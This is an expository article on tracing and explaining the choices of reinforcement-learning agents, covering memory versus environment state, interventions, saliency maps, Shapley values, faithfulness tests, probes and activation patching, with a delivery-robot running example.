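# From observation to action: tracing and explaining the choices of learned agents

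## The loop from observation to action and back

A learned agent is a computer program that acts repeatedly in an environment and whose behavior comes from training instead of rules a programmer wrote. The best-known kind learns by reinforcement. It tries actions and receives a number, the reward, that measures how well it is doing, and training adjusts it to get more reward. Game-playing programs such as AlphaZero learned this way, and so have many experimental robots. Most of these agents choose their actions with a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps whose constants, the weights, are set by training.

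People who rely on such an agent often want to know why it acted as it did. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes a navigation agent that sends a driver along a strange road without giving a reason. The detour may be a sensible way to avoid a traffic jam, but the driver cannot tell it from a fault. Finding out requires both tracing the values inside the agent from its input to its action and working out what those values represented and which of them determined the action.

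### The parts of the loop

Consider a small delivery robot on a pavement. A dog trots across its path and disappears behind a parked van. Two seconds later the camera shows only the van, and the robot brakes. If time runs in numbered steps, each step $t$ has five parts:

1. The environment produces an observation, $o_t \sim O(s_t)$. Here $s_t$ is the environment state, the actual condition of the world: where the dog, the van and the robot are, how wet the pavement is. The observation is the camera picture. The sign $\sim$ means "drawn at random from", since the same scene can give slightly different pictures.
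2. The agent updates its internal state, $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, o_t)$. This is a list of numbers that combines the new picture with whatever the agent has kept from earlier ones.
3. The network computes a score for each possible action, $z_t = g(h_t)$. These raw scores are the logits.
4. The agent takes an action, $a_t \sim \mathrm{softmax}(z_t)$. The softmax function turns scores into probabilities: action $i$ gets $e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$.
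5. The environment moves on, $s_{t+1} \sim T(s_t, a_t)$, where $T$ stands for the transition dynamics, the rule by which an action changes the world. The next observation comes from this new state.

Suppose the robot's scores are 2.0 for braking, 0.5 for going on and −1.0 for steering aside. Softmax gives probabilities of about 0.786, 0.175 and 0.039. The policy consists of $f$, $g$ and the softmax. Reward does not appear in the equations because it is used to train the policy, although some agents also receive the previous reward and action as inputs along with the picture.

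According to *A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the earlier history adds nothing to a prediction of the next state if the present environment state and the action are known. This is why the fifth equation is so short. Observations generally lack this property, since two identical pictures of a van can follow different pasts, one with a dog in it and one without. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore distinguishes a naive policy, which acts on the latest observation alone, from a better one that uses the whole sequence of observations and actions so far. In the naive policy, $f$ ignores $h_{t-1}$, so a robot using it could not brake for a dog it no longer sees.

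### Two things called "state"

Writers on reinforcement learning use "state" for both $s_t$ and $h_t$. *Reinforcement Learning for Portfolio Management* (2019) notes this and defines the two separately. The environment state determines the next observation and reward, while the agent state is any function of the history that the agent uses to select its next action. Surveys of explanation methods do not agree on a definition. Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025), in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define states as possible configurations of the environment. For Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, a state is a set of information from which the agent chooses. Qing and colleagues have the agent observe the current state directly, which removes the distinction between the environment's state and the agent's representation of it.

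This does no harm in chess, where the board hides nothing, but it matters a good deal when a dog is behind a van. "The robot braked because there was a dog in the state" can mean that a dog was there or that the robot's internal numbers carried some trace of one, and either can be true without the other. If the dog ran off a second ago, $s_t$ contains no dog near the van, but $h_t$ may still carry the trace and make the robot brake. An investigator who looks only at a simulator's record of the world will be unable to explain this braking. An investigator can also make the opposite mistake of seeing a dog in that record and assuming the robot had information that never reached its camera.

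The investigator decides where to draw the line between agent and environment. In the five equations, the robot's wheels and battery belong to the environment, although they are inside its casing. LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026), in *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, treat the boundary as a part of the experimental specification that the investigator has to state and cannot infer from calling one half of a system an agent.

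### Why the values in between have no labels

A thermostat compares the temperature of a room with a set point and switches the heating on if the room is colder. Its one intermediate value, "too cold", has that meaning because an engineer assigned it. The same holds for a short list of braking rules. Anyone can check whether a rule such as "brake when something has gone behind an obstacle in the last three seconds" applied.

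Training shifts all of a network's weights a little in whatever direction brings more reward, and nothing in this process requires the fortieth number in $h_t$ to mean "dog". As Barez, Wu and colleagues put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), designers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Designers fix the meaning of only the network's inputs, which are pixels, and its outputs, which are scores for named actions.

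A single value between observation and action may also serve several purposes. *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Explanations for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Huang and Zuo, 2025) examines the neurons, or individual units, of a small network that lands a simulated spacecraft. For each neuron in the layer before the output, it searches for the logical formula that best matches the situations in which the neuron is active. It scores the match by dividing the number of situations where the neuron is active and the formula is true by the number where at least one of these holds, so 1 is a perfect match. One neuron matched "both legs touch the ground" at 0.984. Another reached 0.999, but its formula joins high altitude, high sideways speed and certain kinds of drift or rotation in the air, and a high value on that neuron does not reveal which of them is present. A search that can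 join several conditions with "or" also has many ways to reach a high score. Wider networks landed the craft about as well, but their neurons matched the formulas less closely.

How far this holds in general is an open question. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) starts from the view that single neurons rarely mean anything on their own. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that describing a language model with neurons can be as sparse as describing it with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks trained to sort a model's activity into separate features. If that carries over to agents, the search for meanings gets easier, but researchers still have to do it after training and test the result.

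### Log, causal trace and rationale

Suppose the robot's makers kept a log of the moment it braked, containing the picture, the internal state, the three scores, the random number behind the final draw, and the action. The log is complete in that anyone with the weights can rerun the calculation and get the same action. But it doesn't show which of the thousands of numbers mattered, since nearly all of them went into the calculation.

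To get a causal trace, the makers have to change the robot's input and memory. They paint the van out of the picture, and the robot still brakes. They then take the part of the memory $h_t$ that changed when the dog went by and reset it to its old value, and the score for braking drops from 2.0 to 0. These results are evidence that this part of the memory caused the braking and the van in the picture did not.

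The spacecraft study includes a partial test of this kind. One neuron contributed most to the choice of the left engine, and its formula meant roughly "the craft is to the right of the pad". When Jiang and colleagues shifted the craft from right to left, the neuron's value fell from 4.00 to −4.48 and the agent switched to the main engine. The test shows that position affected the action. It probably did so through that neuron, given the neuron's weight in the score, but to confirm this the researchers would have had to change the neuron alone and leave the craft where it was.

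A rationale goes further than either record. The explanation "The robot braked because it judged that a dog was behind the van and was avoiding a collision" includes one claim about what the numbers represented and another about the agent's aim. The makers could have a flawless causal trace and still be wrong about both. The part of the memory that caused the braking might respond to anything that moves at knee height, including a plastic bag, and training might have favoured stopping beside vans for a reason unrelated to dogs. A fuller log would therefore not resolve the complaint by Cheng and colleagues that neural networks obscure the rationale behind decisions.

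### Setting a value, and asking about one case

The makers' changes to the picture and the memory are interventions. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, regardless of what normally determines it, and lets the variables downstream respond as usual. It is written $do(\cdot)$ to distinguish it from observing that the variable has that value. Suppose that on wet days the robot's software switches on a filter that removes raindrops from the picture, and the robot also brakes more because its wheels slip. Filter and braking then go together in the log, so $P(\text{brake} \mid \text{filter on})$ is high. But if the makers switch the filter on by hand on a dry day and the robot drives as usual, $P(\text{brake} \mid do(\text{filter on}))$ is no higher than before. Rain causes both, so they would stay correlated however many ordinary days were logged, even though the filter does not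 cause braking.

*Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (2020) points out that interventions disturb the system, so it is unclear how far measures built on them describe the undisturbed system. If the makers write a pattern into the robot's memory that the memory would never reach on a street, the braking that follows may be unlike anything the robot does in normal driving.

A counterfactual asks about one particular case, such as whether the robot would still have braked just then if the trace of the dog had been missing and every chance event had stayed the same. The softmax step shows why this differs from asking about the average effect of an intervention. Suppose the software draws a random number between 0 and 1 and brakes if it is below 0.79, goes on if it is between 0.79 and 0.96, and steers aside if it is higher. Without the trace of the dog, the score for braking is 0 and the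 other scores stay the same, so the probabilities become 0.33, 0.55 and 0.12. If the recorded draw was 0.60, the robot braked but would have gone on without the trace. If it was 0.20, the robot would have braked anyway. Removing the trace lowers the probability of braking from 0.79 to 0.33 in both cases, but would have prevented the braking only in the first.

LuValle and colleagues give the extreme case, in which an output is 1 when a switch and a fair coin disagree and 0 when they agree. Moving the switch doesn't change the average output over many tosses, which is one half either way, but it always changes the output if the coin is held fixed. For a robot outside a simulator, the effect of a change with chance held fixed often can't be determined, since nobody can rerun the street with the same dog making the same movements.

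Saulières uses "counterfactual explanation" more narrowly, to mean a statement of which part of the input would have to change for the agent to act differently. Such an explanation is useful, but it does not by itself involve holding the chance events fixed.

### Two routes from an earlier observation

Seeing the dog can lead the robot to brake two seconds later in two ways. The first is through memory. The image of the dog changed the robot's internal state, and the change persisted from step to step until it raised the score for braking. The second is through the robot's own movement. The robot slowed down when it saw the dog, so it is now beside the van instead of past it, and the van fills its camera view. Had it kept its speed, it would not be looking at the van. Even a robot without memory could therefore brake at this point because of the dog, since slowing down earlier changed what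 it sees now.

Both routes usually operate at the same time, and a log of what the robot saw and did records their combined effect. Separating them requires an intervention that blocks one, for instance replaying the environment as recorded while the agent's internal state keeps updating.

### What shared information measures

It is tempting to look for a single number that says how strongly an agent's actions depend on its situation. The common candidate is mutual information. It builds on entropy, $H$, which measures uncertainty in bits: one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The mutual information between states and actions is

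$$I(S;A) = H(A) - H(A \mid S),$$

the uncertainty about the action minus what remains of it once the state is known. *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors* (2023) notes that for a deterministic policy the last term is zero, so that the mutual information is just the entropy of the actions. A robot that brakes in every situation therefore scores zero, however reliably it brakes. The quantity measures how much the two vary together.

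The mutual information between an observation and a later action does not reveal the route that connects them. Suppose two robots see a red or a green light, equally often, and later turn left for red and right for green. The first stores the colour in memory. The second has no memory, but moves to the left or right side of the pavement when it sees the light, and later turns towards whichever side it is on. For both robots, the mutual information between light and turn is exactly one bit. Mutual information also has the same value from action to state as from state to action, and it can be positive when a common cause drives both, as with the rain filter. *Causal Entropy and Information Gain for Measuring Causal Control* (2023) proposes a causal counterpart, the average drop in uncertainty about an outcome when someone sets a variable instead of observing it. This quantity is zero for the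 filter and the braking.

Reid, Hafez and Nazeri (2025), in *Mutual Information Tracks Policy Coherence in Reinforcement Learning*, measured the ordinary, observational mutual information between states and actions while a simulated robot arm learned to move its hand to a target. They logged 200,000 training steps, sorted the hand's distance from the target into 1,000 possible states and the movement commands into 343 possible actions, and counted how often each pair occurred. The mutual information rose from 0.84 to 2.83 bits, while the number of steps the arm needed per attempt fell from about 450 to about four.

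Reid and colleagues take this as evidence of a nearly deterministic policy in which the state determines almost two-thirds of the choice of action. That fraction is 2.83 bits divided by the entropy of the states, 4.44 bits. The entropy of the actions was 6.68 bits, so knowing the state removes about 42 percent of the uncertainty about the action. The remaining 3.85 bits are equivalent to a choice among about 14 equally likely commands. Some of this remaining uncertainty comes from early training, because each figure pools all the steps since the start. As training went on, the places the hand visited and the commands it received both changed, which alone makes states and actions correlate in the pooled data. The starting value is also doubtful, because the first window had only 5,000 samples and estimates from counts tend to be too high when there are many possible pairs and few samples.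 The study gives detailed figures for one of four training runs and describes the others as qualitatively identical.

The rise is large and fits the improvement in performance. The state drives the action in this arm, since the network has no memory and receives the full state. The 2.83 bits do not show which part of the state the network used. For an agent with memory and a partial view, they also would not show by what route the state affected the action.

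In a second experiment, Reid and colleagues froze the trained policy and added noise to either its observations or its commands. The mutual information between state and action barely changed, falling by 0.058 bits with noisy observations and rising by 0.003 bits with noisy commands. The information each state carried about the next distinguished the faults much better, dropping by 1.83 bits with noisy observations and 0.80 bits with noisy commands. Because the experimenters had chosen where to add the noise, they could attribute the difference between the two patterns to where the fault was, for this one arm.

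## Which parts of the observation the action depends on

Mutual information treats the observation as a whole. Researchers use attribution methods to find out which part of an observation led to an action, such as which part of a camera picture made a robot brake. These methods give each part a number for how strongly the action depends on it, and a saliency map shows the numbers as colours over the picture. The methods differ in what they change and what they compare the result with, so two maps of the same decision can disagree even when both are computed correctly.

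### Gradients

The method that needs the least computation takes the gradient $\partial z_a/\partial o_j$, the rate at which the score of action $a$ changes with pixel $j$. One backward pass through the network, the same kind of calculation that training uses, gives the gradient for every pixel. A gradient map shows, for example, how much the score for braking would rise or fall if a pixel became slightly brighter.

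People who look at such a map usually want to know something else. Suppose the robot's score for braking rises with the width of whatever blocks its path, but levels off at 40 pixels. A van 60 pixels wide then has a gradient of zero, because a pixel more or less makes no difference, although the robot would drive on if the van were gone. A method called integrated gradients gets around this. It starts from a baseline picture $o'$, often all black, moves in small steps to the actual picture $o$, and adds up the gradients on the way:

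$$\phi_j = (o_j - o'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial z_a\big(o' + \alpha(o-o')\big)}{\partial o_j}\,d\alpha .$$

The values for all pixels add up to the difference between the score for the actual picture and the score for the baseline. Each value therefore measures how much that pixel contributed to the difference, and it depends on the choice of baseline. An all-black baseline has some meaning for photographs. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used an all-zero baseline for game-playing agents and acknowledged that it had no such meaning in that setting.

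### Blurring a patch

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, objected that changing an image along its gradient tends to produce something no camera or game would show. They proposed changing the picture in a way that has a visible meaning. Their method blurs a small patch around position $(i,j)$, runs the network again and takes half the squared change in the logits:

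$$S(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\lVert z(o_t) - z(o_t^{\,\mathrm{blurred\ at}\ (i,j)})\big\rVert^2 .$$

Repeating this for every fifth pixel across and down gives a full map of how much the policy changes when the network has less information about what is at each spot. In the table-tennis game Pong, for example, blurring the ball makes its position uncertain.

The method blurs only the current frame. If the robot brakes beside a van because of a dog it saw two seconds ago, the map would show no colour for the dog, which is in the robot's memory but no longer in the picture.

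Greydanus and colleagues tested the method on agents they had set up to depend on one region. They added a row of "hint pixels" to the top of each game frame that encoded an expert agent's most likely move, and trained new agents to imitate the expert. Control agents got random hints. The two groups looked the same in play, but their maps differed clearly in all three games, and only the maps for agents with useful hints had strong colour on the hint pixels. This is good evidence that blurring can find a small, isolated region on which the action depends heavily. Most objects in a game are harder cases, because they move, overlap and carry information also found elsewhere in the frame.

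### Shapley values

Changing one part at a time gives misleading scores when two parts carry the same information. Suppose the robot brakes with probability 0.80 if it detects a van blocking the path, a flashing warning light, or both, and with probability 0.20 if it detects neither. When both are present, hiding only one leaves the probability at 0.80, so each scores zero.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Let $F$ be the set of all $n$ features and $v(C)$ the probability of the action when only the features in $C$ are known. The share of feature $i$ is

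$$\phi_i = \sum_{C\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(C\cup\{i\})-v(C)\big].$$

The term in brackets is the change in probability from adding feature $i$ to the features already known. The fraction in front is the proportion of all possible orderings of the features in which exactly those in $C$ come before $i$. With two features there are two orderings, so each has weight one half.

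In an example with two features, "obstacle ahead" and "wet pavement", the probability of braking is 0.20 with neither known, 0.60 with only the obstacle known, 0.30 with only the wetness known, and 0.80 with both known. The obstacle adds 0.40 if it comes first and 0.50 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 0.45. The wetness adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.20 if it comes second, so its share is 0.15. The shares sum to 0.60, the whole rise from 0.20 to 0.80. In the case of the van and the warning light, each feature gets 0.30, which is more sensible than zero.

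*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes the difference between a policy's probability of choosing an action when all features are known and when none are, and divides it among the features. A feature can matter for the action without mattering for success, so *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) computes a separate set of shares for the agent's performance. For example, if a sign directs the robot left or right around a block and both routes are equally long, the sign accounts for the turn but doesn't affect how soon the robot arrives.

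The result also depends on what it means for a feature to be unknown. A common choice is to average over the situations the agent normally meets that share the known features. Suppose the robot's network reads only the van, and the warning light flashes exactly when a van is there. Knowing that the light is flashing then makes a van certain, so the four probabilities are the same as before and the light again gets 0.30, although the network ignores it. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) warns that the shares measure statistical contributions, not causal mechanisms. The exact formula also needs $v$ for every subset of features, and the 64 squares of a chessboard have about $1.8\times10^{19}$ subsets, so large problems require approximations.

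### Why this action and not that one

Half the squared change in the logits combines the changes for all the actions. If a blurred patch raises each of the robot's three scores by 1, every probability stays the same, yet the patch gets a saliency of 1.5. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, found similar problems in saliency maps for Stockfish, a chess program. In one position, Stockfish moves a bishop to trap Black's rook and queen. White's own queen plays no part in the trap, but removing it makes every move worse by about the same amount, so earlier methods coloured it strongly. They also coloured a black pawn whose removal improves a different move but does not change the value of the chosen one.

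Puri and colleagues therefore combine two quantities. The first, $\Delta p$, is how much the chosen action's softmax probability, computed from the actions' expected rewards, falls when a feature is removed. The second is $K = 1/(1+D_{KL})$, where $D_{KL}$ measures how much the removal changes the relative probabilities of the remaining actions. The feature's saliency is the harmonic mean of the two, $2K\Delta p/(K+\Delta p)$, which is low whenever either is low.

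The robot's scores of 2.0 for braking, 0.5 for going on and −1.0 for steering aside show the difference. Blurring patch A lowers the braking score to 1.0. Blurring patch B does not change the braking score but raises the score for steering aside to 0.4.

| | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|
| Half the squared change in the logits | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Fall in the probability of braking | 0.21 | 0.08 |
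| Saliency by the formula of Puri and colleagues | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Fall in the gap between braking and steering | 1.0 | 1.4 |

Patch B matters about twice as much when measured by the squared change, but less than half as much when measured by the action-specific formula. The action-specific result fits patch B's smaller effect on the probability of braking. However, the formula only helps explain why the robot braked, not why it braked instead of steering aside. That choice depends on the gap between the scores for the two actions, which patch B changes more.

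In *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2024) compare the available actions by training a second network, VisionMask, to draw a map for each one. Training rewards the chosen action's map if the agent still takes that action when it sees only the highlighted region, and has no preference among its actions when it sees only the rest. Maps for the other actions should lead the agent away from the action it took.

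Chen and colleagues instead label each feature with the action it favours most. In their Pac-Man experiments, hiding one piece of food at a time linked food to the west of the player with going west. Gradient methods linked some pieces with moves that could not have reached them. To test the labels, they took a vote among the features near the player and counted how often the winning action was the one the agent took. Hiding features one at a time did best in most of their tests. The headline scores are somewhat inflated because they count votes only within whichever distance of the player gave the highest agreement. A vote can also predict the action correctly even if the network computed it some other way.

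### Testing the stories told about saliency maps

In the Pong study, the map showed strong colour on the agent's paddle and very little on the approaching ball. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent had learned a fixed sequence of moves that exploits a predictable opponent. They may be right, but the agent also has a memory, which may already hold the ball's position and speed from earlier frames. If so, blurring the ball in one frame will have little effect on the agent's action, and the map will look the same even if the agent is tracking the ball.

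Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how often researchers check such conclusions. In 11 of the 90 papers they considered, they found 46 claims that used saliency maps as evidence about an agent. All 46 treated the coloured regions as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also proposed an explanation for its behaviour. Only three came with further experimental support. Some claims were too vague for any experiment to refute, such as one that an agent in an underwater game had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

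The study's own tests rely on distinguishing three kinds of intervention. A distortion, which is usually what blurring produces, changes pixels without changing the state of the game or its meaning to a person. A semantics-preserving intervention changes the state of the game but keeps the concept of interest intact, as when someone slides a wall of bricks sideways without closing the hole in it. A fat-hand intervention is meant to change one thing but also changes other relevant things, as moving the player to a new position can.

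Atrey and colleagues used Toybox, a version of several Atari games in which an experimenter can set the position of every object. The game draws the altered frame itself, so the agent sees a picture its environment could have produced. They rewrote each claim so that an experiment could contradict it, in the form "this concept is salient, so the agent has learned this representation, which results in this behaviour". They tested three such claims on agents without memory, using gradient maps, blur maps and maps made by masking whole objects.

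The first claim concerned Breakout, in which a player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Strong agents often open a tunnel at one side and send the ball through it, and maps show strong colour around the tunnel. This suggests that the agent has learned to recognise tunnels and aim at them, in which case a tunnel elsewhere in the wall should get similar colour. Atrey and colleagues tested this by moving the bricks. The colour on the tunnel weakened when they moved the bricks to the left and grew stronger when they moved them to the right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well did not restore the pattern, and neither did mirroring the scene. The colour therefore depended on where the tunnel was, which counts against the agent having a general concept of a tunnel, though it may still aim at a tunnel in the usual place.

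In the maze game Amidar, saliency maps often coloured the displayed score as strongly as the player's figure. Perhaps the agent used the score to track its place on a familiar route. Atrey and colleagues reset the displayed score to zero every few steps, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. These changes reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, often because it died early, but the colouring of the score changed over time in nearly the same way as in normal play.

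The correlation between the change in reward and the change in colour ranged from 0.041 to 0.274 for the object maps. The study describes all but one of these correlations as insignificant, but by its own p-values three of the four are statistically significant. They are still weak, since even the largest accounts for less than 8 percent of the variation. Tampering with the score display lowered the rewards, so the score does affect the agent's actions, and the maps correctly marked it. But the strength of the colour did not indicate how much the behaviour would change, or whether the network used the score to guide its route or in some other way.

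The last claim was that enemies in Amidar become salient as they come near, because the agent has learned to avoid them. In the object maps, the correlations between distance and colour over 1,000 frames of ordinary play ranged from −0.30 to 0.12 for the five enemies, with no consistent direction. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies, every correlation was between −0.07 and 0.04. In the blur maps, nearer enemies did have stronger colour during ordinary play, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32, but when the researchers moved the enemies, a significant correlation remained for only one of the five, at −0.13. Someone who saw only ordinary play would therefore have seen a real pattern but drawn the wrong conclusion about its cause.

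These results come from two games and one kind of network, and Atrey and colleagues described their choice of agent as arbitrary. They recommend using saliency maps to find ideas that are then tested separately. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that researchers studying agents still used the maps mainly in this way and had produced few systematic measurements.

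### Why a correct map can mislead

The environment never produces blurred or masked frames, and training directly constrains a network's responses only to the frames it was trained on. If covering a dog on the pavement with a grey patch makes the robot stop braking, the cause may be the dog's absence or the patch's resemblance to open road. This is less of a problem in chess, where removing a piece usually leaves a position that could occur in some game. Filling part of a frame with plain colour also adds new edges, which is why Greydanus and colleagues used blurring instead.

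Even with a perfectly natural change, finding the region of the picture that affects the action doesn't establish which concept the network responds to there. The network may respond to anything that moves in that region, just as a plastic bag, and not only a dog, might set off the robot's memory. In Amidar, an agent could use the displayed score as a measure of success or as a clock, and a saliency map would colour the same pixels either way. To tell such possibilities apart, an experimenter has to vary one while holding the others fixed, for example by rolling a ball of the dog's size and colour across the pavement.

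### Measuring faithfulness

Since nobody knows in advance what a trained network relies on, researchers usually score attribution methods by removing the parts of the observation that the methods rank highest. The probability of the action should fall quickly as the top-ranked pixels are removed (a deletion test) and rise quickly as they are added to a blank image (an insertion test). *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that such measures of faithfulness are not equivalent. One of them checks whether the attributions add up to the change in the output, which methods designed to meet that condition pass automatically.

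Zuo and colleagues compared VisionMask with five other methods in six environments. In Super Mario Bros, the agent kept its action in 95.9 percent of frames when it saw only the region that VisionMask highlighted. It did so in 16.9 percent of frames with either the blur maps of Greydanus and colleagues or those of Puri and colleagues. This comparison favours VisionMask because Zuo and colleagues trained it to preserve the agent's action, whereas the older maps measure sensitivity and were not designed to be used as masks. In a driving simulator, VisionMask scored only slightly higher than the method of Puri and colleagues, at 98.1 percent against 97.6 percent.

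The scores also depend on what replaces the removed pixels. In another experiment on Super Mario Bros, Zuo and colleagues varied only the replacement. VisionMask's insertion score, where higher is better, was 67.5 with the game's background colour and 51.7 with black. But its deletion score, where lower is better, was 20.4 with the background colour and 16.8 with black. A test that removes pixels has the same weakness as the maps it is used to evaluate, because the agent's response to an artificial frame affects both.

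For agents that act over many steps, the effect of part of the input can be measured on the immediate action or on the outcome of the whole task. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026), a study of robot policies, removed highly ranked parts of the input and reran the whole task from the same starting point. Rankings based on the task's outcome predicted the loss of success better (a score of 0.81) than rankings based on the immediate change in action (0.67), and a random ranking scored 0.28. Keeping only the top-ranked parts restored very little success under any method, so these parts were necessary for the task but far from sufficient.

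Shapley-type methods have had mixed results outside reinforcement learning. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP, a widely used approximation of Shapley values, with the effect of directly changing 116 features extracted from a network's internal activity. SHAP's estimates of how much each feature mattered had a correlation of 0.25 to 0.28 with the measured effects. Its values had no statistically reliable relation to whether a feature pushed the output up or down. Whether the same is true for policies is unknown, but a map that can't distinguish reasons for braking from reasons against it would be of little use to the robot's makers.

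A test with a known answer would be better than any of these scores. In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) present a possible basis for one, a software version of the Atari console that gradients can pass through. It matches a reference emulator in memory and on screen for all 64 games they tried. Every step from joystick to picture is known, so an experimenter can check an attribution against the actual mechanism. So far they have shown only that such checks are feasible. The known mechanism is also the console's rather than that of an agent playing on it, so a method that succeeds there could still fail on a trained network.

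### Naming the features and then removing them

A study of an agent that plays CoinRun approached the problem of concepts differently. In this game, the player runs through a randomly generated level, dodges enemies and buzzsaws, and collects a coin at the end. The agent's network has no memory. It takes one small image at a time and computes an action and a value, which estimates the agent's chance of reaching the coin.

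The researchers used integrated gradients to attribute the value to the activity of a middle layer of the network rather than to pixels. They then compressed the layer's many channels into a few directions, or weighted combinations of channels, that accounted for most of the attribution. To find out what a direction stood for, they looked at the frames and places where it was most active. One direction responded to buzzsaws, another to coins, and another to enemies moving left. The resulting map shows that a buzzsaw at a certain place is lowering the value, while an ordinary saliency map would show only that something at that place matters.

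This helped explain some odd changes in the value. Once, it jumped from 95 to 98 percent for a single step because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background had activated the coin direction. Another time, it dropped from 94 to 85 percent because the player, crouching against a mottled background, had activated the buzzsaw direction.

The researchers then tested their labels by editing the network. If $v$ is the direction for buzzsaws, the matrix $P = I - vv^{\top}/\lVert v\rVert^2$ removes that direction from any activations and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. They built $P$ into the weights of the next layer and let each version of the agent play 10,000 levels.

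| Share of levels failed because of | Original | Buzzsaw direction removed | Left-moving enemy direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buzzsaws | 0.37% | 12.76% | 0.36% |
| Enemies moving left | 0.16% | 0.16% | 4.69% |
| Enemies moving right | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.97% |
| Several causes or others | 0.08% | 0.05% | 0.07% |

Removing the buzzsaw direction increased collisions with buzzsaws more than thirtyfold and left other failures roughly unchanged. The edit for left-moving enemies was less specific, because failures from right-moving enemies rose about eightfold. Enemies in CoinRun can turn around, which may explain part of that rise.

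This answers much of the criticism of saliency maps. The label "buzzsaw" led to a specific prediction that could have failed, and the test used ordinary game frames instead of blurred ones. The test also showed that the direction affects the agent's actions, even though the researchers had found it through the value estimate.

The edit only partly blinded the agent to buzzsaws. When the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible in the picture, the original agent failed in 32.20 percent of levels because of them, and the edit caused only about two-fifths as many failures. Repeating the edit raised that to no more than about half without damaging other abilities, so the network must have other ways of detecting buzzsaws that the map did not show. The experiment also measures an average over thousands of levels, so it does not establish that the buzzsaw direction decided a particular jump. Integrated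 gradients scales the layer's activity up from zero, passing through internal states that the network may never reach in play, so part of the objection to artificial frames also applies inside the network.

The method also needs a network whose features people can name. The researchers found such features mainly in one of the network's five convolutional layers, which process the image, and only when the agent had trained on many different levels. Two of them judged what share of the features made sense in differently trained agents. Their figures ranged from about 4 to 53 percent for agents trained on 100 levels, and from 70 to 96 percent for agents trained on 100,000. These judgements were subjective. The researchers' explanation was that varied training produces readable features, but they called it highly unproven. Agents trained on a narrow task may have few features that anyone can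 label. Finding the remaining routes by which a network detects a buzzsaw requires tools that work directly on its internal values, such as probes and activation patching.

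## What the network computes between observation and action

The edited CoinRun agent still avoided many buzzsaws because its network had other ways of detecting them. To find these, researchers examine the network's activations, the numbers that each layer computes and passes to the next. Networks without memory are the simplest to study because they compute an action from the current observation alone, in a single pass through their layers. Everything they use about the situation must therefore be somewhere in the activations of that pass.

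### Reading a fact with a probe

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some fact about the situation from a network's activations. To build one for the delivery robot, its makers would run the network on several thousand pictures, record the activations $h$ of one layer each time, and label each picture by whether it contains a dog. They would then leave the network as it is and fit new weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

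$$P(\text{dog}\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

is high for pictures with a dog and low for the rest. If the probe is also right about pictures that the makers did not use for the fitting, the layer contains information about dogs in a form that a simple calculation can extract.

The probe's accuracy needs a baseline, because the dog is already in the pixels and even a network with random weights passes some of that information on. Researchers therefore often fit a second probe to an untrained copy of the network. The difference between the two accuracies roughly measures how much more readable training made the fact.

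Even a large difference doesn't show that the network uses the fact. Suppose the robot's last layer has just two numbers: $h_1$ is 1 if there is a dog ahead, and $h_2$ is 1 if the pavement is wet. The score for braking is $2h_1+0h_2$. A probe would read the wetness perfectly from $h_2$, although the wetness has no effect on braking.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* that this happens in real networks. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Some networks saw only pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe of these networks could still tell past from present in new sentences with 78 to 83 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Accuracy was 80 to 83 percent for networks trained on the same number of pairs in mixed tenses.

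Much of this information came from pretrained word vectors, which represent each word as a list of numbers learned from other text. When Ravichander and colleagues trained networks on the full data but started from random word vectors, the probe's accuracy for tense fell to between 60 and 63 percent. An agent built on a pretrained vision network could likewise contain much readable information that its own task never required.

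### Swapping and editing activations

Activation patching tests whether a network uses what a probe can read. It takes four steps:

1. Run the network on a "clean" observation, such as a street with a dog, and note the scores.
2. Run it on a "corrupted" observation that differs in one respect, such as the same street without the dog, and store the activations.
3. Run it on the clean observation again, but replace some chosen activations with the stored ones and let the later layers compute as usual.
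4. Compare the new scores with those from the first step.

In the two-number example, replacing $h_1$ lowers the score for braking from 2.0 to 0, while replacing $h_2$ has no effect. Researchers often report the effect as a fall in the log odds of the action, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is its probability. Here the fall is 2.0. Log odds are convenient because a given change in the score shifts them by the same amount whether the action was likely or unlikely.

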